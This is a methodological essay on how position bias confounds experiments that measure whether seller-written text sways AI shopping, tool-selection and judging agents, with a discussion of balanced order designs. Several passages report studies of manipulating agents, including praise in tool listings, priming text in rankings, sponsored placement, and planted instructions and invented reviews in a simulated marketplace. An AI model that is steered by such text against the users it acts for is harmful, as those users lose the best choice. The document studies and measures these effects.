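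Even with stratification, the experiment needs five times as many trials as it would if the model had no slot preference. When the slot makes a choice almost certain, each trial provides little information about the text's effect, and better analysis cannot recover what is missing.

### Reading a null result

Suppose a balanced experiment with 200 trials per arm finds that the model picks the treated lamp half the time with either description. The margin of error is about 10 points, so the new text might raise the share to as much as 60%. For a model with no slot preference, a 60% share corresponds to a content effect of about 0.4 in log-odds. For a model with a slot preference of b = 3, it corresponds to about 1.7, which would lead the model to pick the treated lamp in 84% of trials if it had no slot preference. The same null result can therefore hide a much stronger influence in a model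 with a large slot preference.

Larger samples narrow this range. If the margin of error is small, a null result shows that the rewriting brings the seller few extra sales from this model when the order is random and the lamps are nearly tied. The experimenter also needs the shares for each slot to state the limit in log-odds, before concluding that the text itself has little influence.

A strong preference for one position can make it impossible to tell whether content affects a model's choices. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, one of the judges that Liu and colleagues examined, picked the first answer in more than 99% of its verdicts on swapped pairs. Its estimated response to quality was zero even after they allowed for position, so they left it out of their test of the formula. Because so few of its choices depended on anything but position, they could not tell whether the judge was insensitive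 to quality or whether its position preference hid the response.

A null result may also not hold under another prompt. Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, was far more sensitive to order when it could reply only with a letter than in a study of other material that collected written reasoning. Suppose an experimenter tested seller text with letter-only replies and found no effect. If a developer then reduced the model's slot preference, the same text might start to win sales even though the model had become no more sensitive to the text.

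## When the effect of content depends on its slot

The two-option model assumes that a new description has the same strength, t, in both slots, which is wrong when the slot changes the description's effect. But a description can also seem to work better in one slot only because of the units we use to measure its effect.

### Differences that depend on the scale

In the earlier example with b = 3 and t = 1, the new description gained the lamp about 3 percentage points in the first slot and 7 in the second. Measured in percentage points, the text is more than twice as effective in the second slot, although it adds exactly 1 to the log-odds in both.

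In statistics, two influences interact when their combined effect differs from the sum of their separate effects. Berrington de González and Cox (2007), in *Interpretation of Interaction*, call an interaction removable if a change of scale makes the influences additive. In a lung cancer study they discuss, smoking multiplied the risk by 21.7, asbestos by 10.2, and both together by 43.1. Multiplying the two separate factors would give about 221, so on that scale each hazard greatly weakens the other's effect. The data were consistent with the extra risks adding, which would give about 31.

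The best scale depends on the question. Percentage points directly measure the extra sales a seller cares about. A researcher who wants to predict the effect in another slot needs a scale on which the effect stays roughly constant. *The Differential Geometry of Homogeneity Spaces Across Effect Scales* (2015) argues on theoretical grounds that differences in percentage points vary more between groups than odds ratios do, which favours log-odds for such predictions.

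A real interaction, in the sense used here, is one that remains on the log-odds scale. Let t₁ be the effect of the new text in the first slot and t₂ its effect in the second. The log-odds of picking the treated item are then

- q + t₁ + b when it is in the first slot
- q + t₂ − b when it is in the second slot

Subtracting the log-odds for the original text in the same slot cancels q and b, leaving t₁ or t₂. The interaction is t₁ − t₂, which an experimenter can calculate from four shares, one for each text in each slot.

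Changing the scale can't remove an interaction in which the text reverses the effect of the slot. For example, if an item does better in the first slot with plain text but better in the second with praise, slot and text aren't additive on any scale.

### Praise in the first slot and the second

*Advertising to Agents* contains both kinds of case. In each trial, Wang gave a model two tool listings and a request, such as one for a weather forecast, and the model had to call one of the tools. The listings differed only in praise, only in a checkable specification or only in order. The praise was a superlative ("A world-class weather forecast tool"), a claim of popularity, an expert endorsement, a promise of good outcomes or all four combined ("stacked praise"). Wang tested every pair in both orders.

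Wang tested two small models, GPT-5.4-nano on 11 kinds of tool and GPT-5.4-mini on three of them, after fixing the hypotheses and analysis. Averaged over both orders, a checkable specification added 28 points to a tool's share for nano and 40 for mini, while stacked praise added 43 or 44. On other kinds of tool that Wang had set aside until the analysis was final, stacked praise added 35 and 31 points.

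The split by slot, which Wang added after seeing the data, shows how unevenly these gains fell.

| Text on the treated tool | Nano, first slot | Nano, second slot | Mini, first slot | Mini, second slot |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No praise | 76% | 29% | 86% | 8% |
| Superlative | 81% | 86% | 94% | 79% |
| Popularity | 73% | 67% | 84% | 42% |
| Expert endorsement | 63% | 56% | 95% | 47% |
| Good outcomes | 64% | 53% | 78% | 24% |
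| All four | 94% | 98% | 98% | 82% |

For nano, stacked praise added 18 points in the first slot and 69 in the second. Part of that difference arises because the tool in the first slot started at 76% and could gain at most 24 points. But Wang also reports that praise multiplied the odds by 5 in the first slot and by 130 in the second (1.6 and 4.9 in log-odds).

The figure of 130 is imprecise because nano passed over the praised tool in only a handful of second-slot trials. Even if the true share there were 95% instead of 98%, praise would still add about 3.8 to the log-odds, more than twice its effect in the first slot. For mini, praise adds 2.1 in the first slot and 4.0 in the second, but the first-slot share of 98% means that only about one trial in 45 went to the rival. One trial more or less would change the 2.1 greatly, so mini's data can't show whether the effect differs between slots.

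The tools Wang set aside provide better evidence for nano. When the two listings were identical, nano picked the first-listed tool 65 points more often than the second. With stacked praise on one tool, it picked that tool in 75% of trials when it came first and in 100% when it came second. The advantage moved from the first slot to the second, so this interaction does not depend on the choice of scale. Wang's data do not show why nano responds more to praise in the second slot.

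Claude Sonnet 4.6's results are closer to the case in which only the scale is responsible. In Wang's unplanned exploratory study, which used longer sales copy, Claude picked the sales-heavy tool in 67.5% of trials and the second-listed tool in 74%. Because the orders were balanced, it must have picked the sales-heavy tool in about 44% of trials when it came first and 92% when it came second. When both listings were neutral, it picked the first tool in 21% of trials and the second in 79%. The sales copy therefore added about 23 percentage points in the first slot and 13 in the second, but about 1.1 in log-odds in both.

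The match may be this close partly by luck, because the figures pool five kinds of tool. For the two kinds where Claude barely favoured either slot, it picked the sales-heavy tool 89% of the time, which suggests a text effect stronger than 1.1.

### How the slot preference changes with the listings

The same interaction appears when we measure how the text changes the slot's effect. The table gives the first-listed tool's share minus the second's, in percentage points. In the numeric-limit rows, one tool's limit is too small for the job, such as three recipients for a newsletter with 120 subscribers.

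| The two listings | Nano | Mini |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Identical | +72 | +72 |
| Equivalent, without praise | +47 | +78 |
| One tool does not cover the place or language needed | 0 | 0 |
| Numeric limits in ordinary prose, praise on the weaker tool | −71 | −14 |
| Numeric limits in labelled fields, praise on the weaker tool | −48 | −26 |
| Numeric limits in labelled fields, no praise | −20 | 0 |

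The slot preference may have persisted even where the result was zero, since a large enough difference in merit hides any b. It did change where the result reversed. In the two-option model, nano's b goes from about 1.8 with identical listings to about −1.8 with numeric limits in prose. Praise seems to be part of the cause, because nano's reversal was much weaker without it. But a gap of −20 remained when the listings contained only facts, so comparing two numbers may itself lead nano to favour the second slot.

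A seller may want to know whether praise can make up for a bad slot. With nano, stacked praise could, since a tool with it in the second slot won 98% of trials, compared with 76% for a plain tool in the first. With mini, the shares were 82% and 86%, too close to tell apart. Superlatives were the only single kind of praise with which a tool in the second slot did clearly better than a plain tool in the first with nano.

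Wang also ran an exploratory test with five tools, one of which had sales-heavy text. Three models picked that tool in every trial, wherever it was in the list. The text could therefore overcome any slot preference those models had, but the test doesn't show whether its effect was equally strong in each slot.

### Placement in a list of seven

In *Welcome to the Age of Agent Ads*, Davidson, Šakota and colleagues (2026) had eight models rank seven listings, one of which (the treated listing) carried an added claim. In some conditions the models also received a separate explanatory text that made the claim seem important to the user. The researchers put the treated listing at the top, middle or bottom of the list, and the explanatory text before or after the list. The table shows how often the treated listing ended up in the model's top two, which would happen 29% of the time by chance.

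| Listings | Treated listing's place | Claim alone | Explanation after the list | Explanation before the list |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Supplements | Top | 39% | 53% | 98% |
| | Middle | 23% | 35% | 99% |
| | Bottom | 15% | 32% | 99% |
| Holiday rentals | Top | 54% | 61% | 69% |
| | Middle | 41% | 46% | 71% |
| | Bottom | 36% | 43% | 66% |
| Beauty products | Top | 31% | 62% | 100% |
| | Middle | 39% | 56% | 100% |
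| | Bottom | 29% | 51% | 100% |
| Jobs | Top | 38% | 52% | 93% |
| | Middle | 40% | 50% | 93% |
| | Bottom | 35% | 47% | 93% |

When the explanation came after the list, the treated listing did best at the top in all four categories. For supplements and rentals, this is a position effect, because they also did best at the top with the claim alone, which barely affected rankings by itself. Compared with the claim alone, the explanation added 14, 12 and 17 points for supplements at the top, middle and bottom, and 7, 5 and 7 points for rentals. Each of these gains has a margin of error of about 8 points, so there is no sign that the explanation worked better at the top. Beauty products may be an exception, with gains of 31 points at the top and 17 in the middle.

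With the explanation before the list, the treated listing's place made almost no difference. We can learn little from this in three categories, because the rates were already at least 93%. In rentals, which are more informative, the explanation added about 15 percentage points at the top and 30 in the other two places, or about 0.6 and 1.2 in log-odds. That looks like a real interaction between the explanation and the listing's place, although the figures pool eight models that may differ.

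The explanation's position mattered more than the listing's. An explanation placed before the list raised the treated listing's rank for almost every model in every category. For most models, it worked significantly less well after the list in at least one category. Davidson and colleagues suggest that models give more weight to text that primes them before they read the options.

Comparing an explanation before the list with one after it is fair only if both come from the same source, as they did when the explanation was part of the user's message. In the table's figures, a search tool supplied the explanation that came after the list, so the two positions differ in source as well as place. The source matters because developers train models to give less weight to tool results than to users.

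Models might also be more suspicious of a text that comes last. In the written explanations that Davidson and colleagues checked, Claude Opus 4.8 identified the manipulation at most 2% of the time when the text came before the list, but 10% to 32% of the time when it came after the list, still in the user's message. Suspicion can explain only part of the weaker effect, since the other models rarely mentioned manipulation with the text in either position.

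### Which text the model reads first

Reading one option might also change how a model judges the next. In *Tampered ML*, Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues (2026) took experiment designs from published machine-learning papers and made a copy of each with one methodological flaw. Models saw each of the 1,858 pairs in both orders and had to say which design was sounder. GPT-5.5 was right in exactly one order for 14% of pairs, and Claude Opus 4.6 for 47%.

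When a model was right in only one order, it was usually the order with the sound design first. The researchers hypothesize that reading the flawed design first distorts the model's judgement of the sound one. But an ordinary preference for whichever design comes first would produce the same pattern.

Ebadian and colleagues had another model read the reasoning behind answers that were correct in only one order, to check whether they were lucky guesses. In 92% of Claude Opus 4.6's cases, the reasoning identified the planted flaw and why it mattered, so the model had used the content. It could still have noticed the flaw in both orders and let a preference for one slot decide a close choice, or the reading order could have affected how it judged the designs. Pairs of equally sound designs would help to separate these explanations, since they would measure the slot preference alone. If that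 preference were too small to account for the errors on flawed pairs, the reading order would probably be affecting the judgement itself.

Some of the reasoning does point that way. In one example, a model criticized the flawed design for excluding certain results when the sound design came first, but praised the same exclusion when the sound design came second. However, a model may choose by slot and then produce arguments to fit the choice.

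Order also affected models that gave the right answer both times. Several of them, especially the Claude Opus models, reasoned longer and reported less confidence when the sound design came second. So order can affect how a model reaches its choice even when the gap between the slots is zero.

The benchmark probably exaggerates how often order matters, because the researchers removed pairs that certain models had solved in both orders. They also had models score each design alone, which rules out any effect of order within a pair. Accuracy was then 4 to 19 points lower than the average over both orders. It fell least for Claude Opus 4.6, which had the strongest position bias.

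Praise moved nano more from the second slot, whereas the explanatory text in the ranking study worked better before the list. These experiments therefore don't show a general rule about whether text works better early or late. An experimenter can't assume that a result from one slot will hold in another, or even that the effect will go in the same direction.

### Reporting a fixed slot or an average

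With nano, an expert endorsement lowered a tool's share from 76% to 63% in the first slot and raised it from 29% to 56% in the second. The average is a gain of 7 points, which hides the fall in the first slot. Promises of good outcomes show the same pattern. Each share rests on roughly 165 trials, so the fall of 13 points is only slightly larger than chance would usually produce and would need to be tested again. Berrington de González and Cox discuss a medical parallel, in which men who drank a lot of coffee had about a third of the usual risk of Parkinson's disease, but women who did so had no lower risk. They call an average over the two sexes meaningless.

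Testing an item in one fixed slot is appropriate when the item will always appear in that slot. If a shop puts every sponsored lamp at the top of the page, a seller needs to know whether a new description helps there, so both arms of the experiment should place the lamp first. The result doesn't show whether the description would help a lamp further down the page.

An average over slots is the right quantity for forecasting sales when the item moves around, provided that the weights match how often it occupies each slot. Buecheler and colleagues make this point about their own balanced experiment, which measures choices under a policy of showing each order half the time and not a preference free of position. With two slots, the expected gain is

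w × (gain in the first slot) + (1 − w) × (gain in the second slot)

where w is the fraction of the time that the item comes first. For nano and the expert endorsement, w = 0.5 gives a gain of 7 points, but w = 0.8 gives a loss of 5. The endorsement would cost the tool picks whenever it came first more than about two-thirds of the time.

Neither quantity is enough to describe how susceptible a model is. The experimenter can report a single effect in log-odds if t₁ and t₂ are similar, but has to report both if they differ. Pooling the slots first doesn't solve the problem, because a pooled odds ratio can lie outside the range of the separate ones (*On Modeling and Estimation for the Relative Risk and Risk Difference*, 2015).

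Even a pooled figure inside the range can mislead. Wang's pooled odds ratio for stacked praise on nano is 23. Applied to the shares without praise, it predicts that the praised tool would win 99% of trials in the first slot and 90% in the second. The actual shares were 94% and 98%, so the prediction is wrong about which slot has the higher share.

Separate results for each slot are probably still necessary even if the prompt tells the model to disregard position. When Allouah and colleagues added such an instruction to their shopping prompt, the agents' position effects did not shrink significantly.

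Separate results for each slot require more data. If the estimates for the two slots are equally precise, the difference between them has twice the standard error of their average. An experiment that can just detect an average gain of 10 points therefore needs about four times as many trials to detect a 10-point difference between the slots.

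## When content changes the position itself

In the experiments so far, the researcher decided where each item appeared. In a real shop, a search engine may rank items partly by the sellers' own text, so the text can affect a model's choice by changing an item's position. An agent that can click also decides which listings to open first, and the text can influence that order too.

### Direct and total effects

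The total effect of a text is the change in an item's share when the text can also change the item's slot. The direct effect is the change in share with the slot held fixed. Suppose a new description raises a lamp's chance of reaching the top slot from 10% to 30%. With the old description, the model picks the lamp 40% of the time in the top slot and 10% of the time elsewhere. The new description adds 2 percentage points in any slot.

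| | Chance of the top slot | Share in the top slot | Share elsewhere | Overall share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original text | 10% | 40% | 10% | 13% |
| New text, slots as before | 10% | 42% | 12% | 15% |
| New text, slots free to respond | 30% | 42% | 12% | 21% |

An experimenter who holds the slots fixed finds a gain of 2 points, and a seller who watches sales in the live shop finds 8. The other 6 points are the indirect effect:

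total effect = direct effect + (change in the chance of the top slot) × (gap between the slots)

8 = 2 + 0.2 × 30

The direct effect shows whether the wording sways the model. The total effect is the seller's actual gain, which also depends on the search engine. If the search engine ignored descriptions, the same text would gain only 2 points, even though the model would be just as easy to persuade. Total effects therefore don't show which of two models is more easily swayed if the models shop through different search engines.

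The two effects can also have opposite signs. If the new description drops the words that shoppers search for, the lamp's chance of the top slot might fall from 30% to 10%. Persuasion then adds 2 points and the worse placement subtracts 6, so the total effect is −4 points and the lamp loses sales.

When the slot also moderates the text's effect, the direct effect can be defined in more than one way. Suppose the text adds 12 points in the top slot and 2 elsewhere. The direct effect is then 3 points if we use the lamp's original chances of landing in each slot, but 5 points if we use its chances after the text is added. The total effect is 11 points either way, so the indirect effect is 8 points in the first case and 6 in the second. Anyone reporting a direct effect should therefore state which chances they used.

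### When the search engine reads the new text

Many studies of how web pages get cited by AI search tools measure only the direct effect. *What Gets Cited* (2026), for example, gives models a simulated search result with two sources, without calling a search engine, and shows most pairs in both orders. Selvam and Ghosh used results from real searches but inserted their rewritten pages afterwards. Averaged over both orders, a version with headings and lists received about half a citation more per answer than a prose version of the same facts. Their experiment can't show whether a search engine would have ranked the two versions equally.

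In *SAGEO Arena*, Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026) let a rewrite change a page's search ranking. They took a page that their search system had retrieved from a collection of 171,003 web pages and passed to the model, rewrote it, put it back and ran the same query again. The system first ranked pages with BM25, a standard method that scores the words a page shares with the query, and a second program then reordered the top-ranked pages.

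Pages often lost their place in the ranking when only their main text was rewritten. According to *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026), a survey of the field, the rewritten pages appeared in the top 20 about 9% less often and in the reordered top 10 about 16% less often. The model cited them about 6% less often. Citations may have fallen less because the rewriting helped a page once the model read it, or because the pages that kept their place were simply better.

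The design favours finding losses because every page had already reached the model before the rewriting. A page could therefore only keep its place among the results or lose it. The experiment could not detect pages that rewriting would have brought into the results for the first time.

Other researchers found a gain with the same ranking method. *Diagnosing and Repairing Citation Failures in Generative Engine Optimization* (2026) splits the chance of a citation into two factors:

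P(cited) = P(retrieved) × P(cited, given retrieved)

In one test, the study's rewriting system raised the chance of retrieval from 51.7% to 67.4% and the chance that a retrieved page was cited from 85.2% to 89.4%. The overall chance of a citation rose from 43.6% to 59.8%. About 13 of those 16.2 points came from better retrieval and about 3 from more citations among retrieved pages. An experiment that always included the page would have missed most of the benefit. The 3 points are not purely a direct effect, because rewriting changed which pages the model saw and may have changed their order.

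### Rewriting a document or moving it

*C-SEO Bench* (Puerto, Gubri and colleagues, 2025) compares rewriting a document with moving it earlier in the model's input. It has two tasks, recommending products and answering questions. The products are retail goods, video games and books, and the questions draw on general web pages, news and debates. These six domains contain more than 1,900 queries and 16,000 documents in total. In the product task, the model usually sees ten descriptions and recommends the best five.

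The researchers measured success by how early the model cites a document:

rank gain = citation rank before − citation rank after

A product that rises from fourth recommendation to second has a gain of 2. The rewrites included a more authoritative tone, added statistics, simpler language and a summary at the top. The table shows the highest average gain from any rewrite in each domain, next to the gain from moving the original document to the first slot.

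| Domain | GPT-4o-mini, best rewrite | GPT-4o-mini, first slot | Claude 3.5 Haiku, best rewrite | Claude 3.5 Haiku, first slot |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Retail | 0.36 | 2.77 | −0.29 | 1.61 |
| Video games | 0.24 | 1.89 | 0.00 | 0.93 |
| Books | 0.14 | 1.60 | 0.06 | 0.61 |
| Web | 0.10 | 0.87 | 0.03 | 0.35 |
| News | 0.00 | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.31 |
| Debate | 0.32 | 1.54 | 0.18 | 0.56 |

Only three gains from rewriting were statistically significant, all with GPT-4o-mini. The summary helped in retail and video games, and a general polish helped in retail. Even the summary left 61% of retail products at the same rank, raised 26% and lowered 13%.

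With Claude 3.5 Haiku, seven quite different rewrites each lowered a retail product by about half a place (0.43 to 0.53). GPT-4o-mini wrote all of them, so a feature they shared may have mattered more than their individual styles. Comparing them with a neutral rewrite by GPT-4o-mini would help test this.

To interpret these gains, we need to know whether the documents kept the same order before and after rewriting. The paper says the product descriptions came "in an unsorted order" and refers to documents' original positions, but it does not state whether the order stayed the same. The spread of the results suggests that it did. Gains from moving retail products to a chosen slot had a standard deviation of about 2 places, compared with 1.0 to 1.5 for rewriting. If the researchers had reshuffled the list between runs, the gains from rewriting would probably have varied about as much as those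 from moving. A random reshuffle would in any case have added noise without favouring the rewritten document.

The gains from rewriting are therefore best read as direct effects. No search engine re-ranked the rewritten documents, and Puerto and colleagues say they did not examine how rewriting and search rank interact. In the lamp example, they measured the 2 points and the gap between the slots, but not the change in the chance of getting the top slot. Their results show that these rewrites did little for a document in a given position, but its owner might gain or lose much more through a change in search rank.

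The comparison also sets an edit to the text against a large change of position. The researchers moved documents to the first of ten slots by hand, which lifts a randomly chosen document 4.5 slots on average. They conclude that traditional search optimisation, which tries to raise a page's search rank, is far more effective than rewriting for the model. The experiment doesn't establish this on its own, because it measured the effect of a better slot but not how often search optimisation achieves one.

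Moving a document by one slot gives a fairer comparison with rewriting it. In retail with GPT-4o-mini, a document in the second slot did 1.1 places better than one in the third, about three times the gain from the best rewrite. A document in the seventh slot did only 0.09 places better than one in the eighth, a quarter of the gain from the best rewrite. A seller near the bottom of the list might therefore gain more from rewriting the text than from moving up one slot, at least with this model.

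Both effects also depend on what rival sellers do. As more documents in a list adopted the same kind of rewrite, the average gain shrank towards zero, because one document can rise only if another falls. Likewise, one document can move up a slot only if another moves down. In the lamp example, one seller can expect the 8-point gain if the others keep their old text.

### Displayed order and reading order

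When an agent can open pages, it determines the order in which full descriptions enter its context, which may differ from the order in which the shop displays the items. If the agent chooses what to open after seeing titles and short summaries, the seller's text can affect this reading order even when the displayed order is random.

Suppose two equally good lamps appear side by side, each on the left in half the trials. The agent opens both pages, and in 70% of trials it buys the lamp it opened first. With plain titles, it opens each lamp first half the time and buys each half the time. One seller then adds "award-winning" to the title, and the agent opens that lamp first in 80% of trials, whichever side it is on. The lamp's share of sales rises to 0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 30% = 62%, even though the phrase doesn't affect how the agent compares the two descriptions.

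Randomising the display made the lamp's average position on the page the same in both arms, so the 12-point gain is a real total effect of the phrase. The only mistake would be to treat it as the direct effect with reading order held fixed, which is zero.

Wadi and Ma (2026), in *Does Rank Still Matter?*, separated the decision to inspect a listing from the decision to buy it. They ran 7,000 shopping sessions with five language models at different levels of reasoning effort and compared the results with data on human shoppers. The models searched more extensively than people did. They were less likely to inspect lower-ranked listings, as people are, but the effect was smaller. Unlike people, they were least likely to inspect listings in the middle.

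This pattern limits what a seller can achieve with text on the product page. If that text adds 10 percentage points to the chance of a sale once the agent opens the page, it adds 9 points overall for a listing the agent opens 90% of the time and 5 for one it opens half the time. Text in the title or summary can also change whether the agent opens the page.

In the choice stage, Wadi and Ma found position effects mainly at lower reasoning effort. More effort also reduced the penalty for middle listings in every model that had one. Testing the same model at two effort settings could therefore produce different results for both position and seller text.

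More reasoning may help less when the catalogue is too large to read, because an agent can't consider products it never reaches. *CAVEAT* (Li, Epperson and colleagues, 2026) tested shopping agents in simulated shops that used eight commercial tactics, including sponsored placement and biased ranking, to steer them away from the best product. With about 70 products per task, GPT-5.6-Sol bought the best one in 51.7% of trials at low effort and 90.0% at high effort. With 2,112 products on 88 pages of results, the high-effort agent never bought the best one in 50 trials, and each time it stopped on the first page. With the tactics switched off, it had succeeded in 90% of trials. Several tactics operated at once, so we can't attribute the whole loss to order.

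### The first offer to arrive

Sellers' offers may also reach an agent one at a time. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) simulates a market in which customers' agents search for a restaurant or building contractor, exchange messages with the businesses' agents, and pay for one of the offers they receive.

The researchers measured the effect of list position by giving the customer's agent three identical businesses and varying only their positions in the search results. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose each position about equally often. Qwen3-4B, a small model, chose the business listed third 57% of the time for restaurants and 67% for contractors.

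Arrival order mattered far more than list position. Across the models tested, agents accepted the first offer in 60% to 100% of cases and almost never accepted the third. The 60% was for GPT-4.1 with contractors, where it accepted the third offer in 13% of cases. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted the first offer every time in some conditions. A test of list position alone would have suggested that Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected by order.

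An agent may always take the first offer because of when it stops looking rather than how it weighs the options. If it pays as soon as it has an acceptable offer, it never reads the later ones, so their text can't influence it. Bansal and colleagues describe the result as a 10- to 30-fold advantage for speed over quality, but these selection rates don't show how much better a late offer would have to be to win.

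Another of their experiments suggests that some agents do compare offers. When the search gave each agent the three best matches for its customer's request, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible outcome. They did better than choosing at random among businesses that met every requirement, which they could not have done if they had ignored price. These models are from 2025, and newer ones may wait longer before accepting an offer.

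Arrival order can be a mediator too. Most of the models contacted only a few of the businesses in their search results, so a persuasive description could get a business contacted first and give it the first chance to make an offer. Suppose an agent always accepts the first offer from one of three equally good restaurants, and a new description raises one restaurant's chance of replying first from 33% to 50%. Its sales share rises by 17 points, entirely because its offer arrives first more often. If the experimenter instead delivered the offers in a fixed sequence, the description would appear to have no effect.

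The marketplace study also tested false credentials, invented reviews and planted instructions in business descriptions, and counted the payments each business received. Payments reflect the total effect of this text, including any change in whom the agent contacted and whose offer came first. They are the right measure of what a dishonest business could gain, but they don't identify the stage at which the text worked.

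### Items the agent did not open

Analysing only the listings an agent opens excludes text on unopened pages, which cannot have swayed the agent. But if the text affects which listings the agent opens, the opened listings in the two arms are no longer comparable.

Suppose an experimenter runs 200 shopping trials in each arm. In half of them, the lamp suits the customer's request well, and the agent buys it 50% of the time after opening its page. In the other half, the lamp suits the request poorly, and that rate is 10%. A new title attracts the agent to the page in the poorly suited trials but doesn't change how often it buys the lamp after opening the page.

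| | Opened, good fit | Opened, poor fit | Purchases | Share of opened trials | Share of all trials |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original title | 80 | 20 | 42 | 42% | 21% |
| New title | 80 | 80 | 48 | 30% | 24% |

The new title increases the lamp's sales by 3 points and has no effect on the agent's decision after it opens the page. Comparing only the trials in which the agent opened the page makes the title appear to reduce the lamp's share by 12 points, because the extra visits came from customers whom the lamp suited poorly. A title that discouraged such visits would make the text look more persuasive than it is, because only customers whom the lamp suited well would remain.

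Randomising the titles doesn't fix this, because the agent sees the title before deciding whether to open the lamp, and only the trials in which it does are compared. Comparing only trials in which the agent opened the lamp first has the same weakness, since a request that suits the lamp may lead the agent both to open it early and to buy it. Adjusting for how well the request fits would remove the bias in this example, but in practice the experimenter would have to measure everything that affects both opening and buying.

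Selvam and Ghosh faced a similar problem when they looked only at pairs in which the model cited at least one of the two documents in both orders. In those pairs, the target document's share of the citations was 10.5 points larger when it came first and had headings and lists. The researchers treat this result as descriptive because the citations determined which pairs remained.

Selection can't explain every difference among opened items. In one *CAVEAT* experiment, Li, Epperson and colleagues moved an inferior product from its usual place to a sponsored slot near the top. Before the move, the agent opened the product's page in 45 of 60 trials and never bought it. After the move, it opened the page in all 60 and bought the product in 48. Even if all 15 additional visits had ended in a purchase, that would explain only 15 of the 48 purchases. The sponsored slot must also have changed what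 the agent did after opening the page, perhaps by making it stop looking before it found something better.

To estimate the total effect, an experimenter can keep every trial and count unopened items as not bought. The opening rate in each arm is a second outcome that shows whether the text attracted more visits. Estimating the direct effect requires a separate test that gives the model all the descriptions in an order the experimenter sets. This test can't replace the first because it doesn't measure how the agent searches.

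## Experimental designs that balance order

An experimenter who controls the order of a list has to decide which orders to show and how often. Agricultural researchers faced the same problem a century ago, because a wheat variety sown on a fertile strip looked better than it was, just as an item does in a list position the model favours. Fisher (1926), in *The arrangement of field experiments*, wrote that the layout of such trials should make comparisons more precise and give a valid estimate of their error. Wishart, in *Methods of Field Experimentation and the Statistical Analysis of the Results*, names randomised blocks and the Latin square as the two simplest layouts that do both. A random shuffle of a complete list is a randomised block, and most of the other designs below are Latin squares or build on them.

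### Swapping a pair

Two items have only two orders, so showing each order equally often fully balances order, but it doesn't balance other differences between the items. Fitch (2026, *Words Speak Louder Than Order*) gave Gemma 4-e4b, a small Google model, two conflicting notes, such as an old guideline that recommended "Agile" and a recent update that recommended "Waterfall". If the model picks "Waterfall" in both orders, that may be because the update recommended it or because the model is biased towards that word. Fitch therefore also swapped which note recommended which word, giving four versions of each test.

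An experimenter can do the same with lamps by putting the new text on lamp A in half the trials and on lamp B in the rest. The log-odds of picking A are then as follows.

| | A listed first | A listed second |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New text on A | q + t + b | q + t − b |
| New text on B | q − t + b | q − t − b |

The average of the top row minus the average of the bottom row is 2t, whichever lamp is better. The left column minus the right gives 2b in the same way. The sum of the top-left and bottom-right cells should equal the sum of the other two. Fitch used this as a check and dropped a word pair that failed it. The check can't detect text that works better in one slot, because that difference becomes part of the estimate of b. Adding trials in which neither lamp has new text gives a separate estimate of b.

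### Random shuffles and full permutations

Five items have 120 possible orders and eight have 40,320. Showing every order balances both the positions of the items and their sequence, but with eight lamps and two arms it takes more than 80,000 trials.

Most experimenters instead shuffle the list independently for each trial. This favours no item on average but leaves imbalances due to chance. For example, when a model with b = 3 chooses between two equal lamps in a balanced test, a new text with t = 1 adds 5 percentage points to one lamp's share. If each arm has 200 shuffled trials, that lamp comes first about 100 times per arm, give or take 7. This variation alone typically shifts the difference between the arms by 4 or 5 points, nearly as much as the text does.

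### Rotation

A cyclic rotation moves the top item to the bottom for each new page. Four items need only four pages.

| | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Page 1 | A | B | C | D |
| Page 2 | B | C | D | A |
| Page 3 | C | D | A | B |
| Page 4 | D | A | B | C |

Each item appears once in each slot, but its neighbours hardly change. B comes directly after A on three of the four pages. Of the 12 possible ordered pairs of neighbours, four occur three times each and the other eight never occur. If D is an overpriced lamp that makes the next lamp look cheap, A benefits on three pages while B and C never do.

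If both arms use the same rotation, A has this advantage in both, so it doesn't confound the comparison. But the new text might have a different effect after an overpriced lamp than after a cheap one, and the rotation would mostly test it after the overpriced one.

A Latin square is a table where each item appears exactly once in every row and every column, and a rotation is the simplest kind. Drawing a new random square for each set of pages varies which items appear next to each other across the experiment, though not evenly within any one square.

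### Williams designs

Williams (1949), in *Experimental Designs Balanced for the Estimation of Residual Effects of Treatments*, dealt with experiments that apply several treatments in turn to the same unit, where the effect of one may last into the next. His designs balance the slots and also which item directly precedes which. For four items, one such square is:

| | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
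| Page 1 | A | B | D | C |
| Page 2 | B | C | A | D |
| Page 3 | C | D | B | A |
| Page 4 | D | A | C | B |

All 12 neighbour pairs now occur exactly once, with no more pages than the rotation used. The design needs as many pages as items when the number of items is even, and twice as many when it is odd.

Some features of the order remain unbalanced. B follows A only at the top of the page, and A never appears two places before C. Williams also gave designs that balance the influence of items further back. These require n(n − 1) pages for n items, where n is a prime or a power of a prime, so five items need 20 pages and eight need 56.

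| Design | Pages for five items | Pages for eight items | Balances | Leaves unbalanced |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All permutations | 120 | 40,320 | Slots and all sequences | Nothing about order |
| Independent shuffles | Any number | Any number | Slots and all sequences, on average | Chance differences |
| Rotation | 5 | 8 | Slots | Neighbours |
| Random Latin square | 5 | 8 | Slots | Neighbours, within each square |
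| Williams design | 10 | 8 | Slots and direct neighbours | Items further apart |

A language model's verdict on an item can depend on the items just before it. Li and Ding (2026), in *Trustworthy Method Comparison with AI Judges*, had three models accept or reject 30 research proposals one after another, in 200 random orders. Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted 73.0% of proposals that followed a rejection and 66.6% of those that followed an acceptance. The other two models showed a similar pattern, and for Claude Haiku 4.5 the influence reached back three proposals, further than a basic Williams design balances. Because these models judged each proposal in turn, the effect may be smaller or absent when an agent reads a whole page and picks one item.

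Li and Ding find that a Williams square can identify the best item more reliably than random shuffles when the items are close in quality, without extra computation. Each time they repeat the square, they randomly reassign the items to its letters. *Sixteen models, fewer than two voices* (2026) used such a design to offer models ten therapeutic frameworks for each of 15 case descriptions. It used ten of the more than 3.6 million possible orders, three times each.

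### Using the same shuffles in both arms

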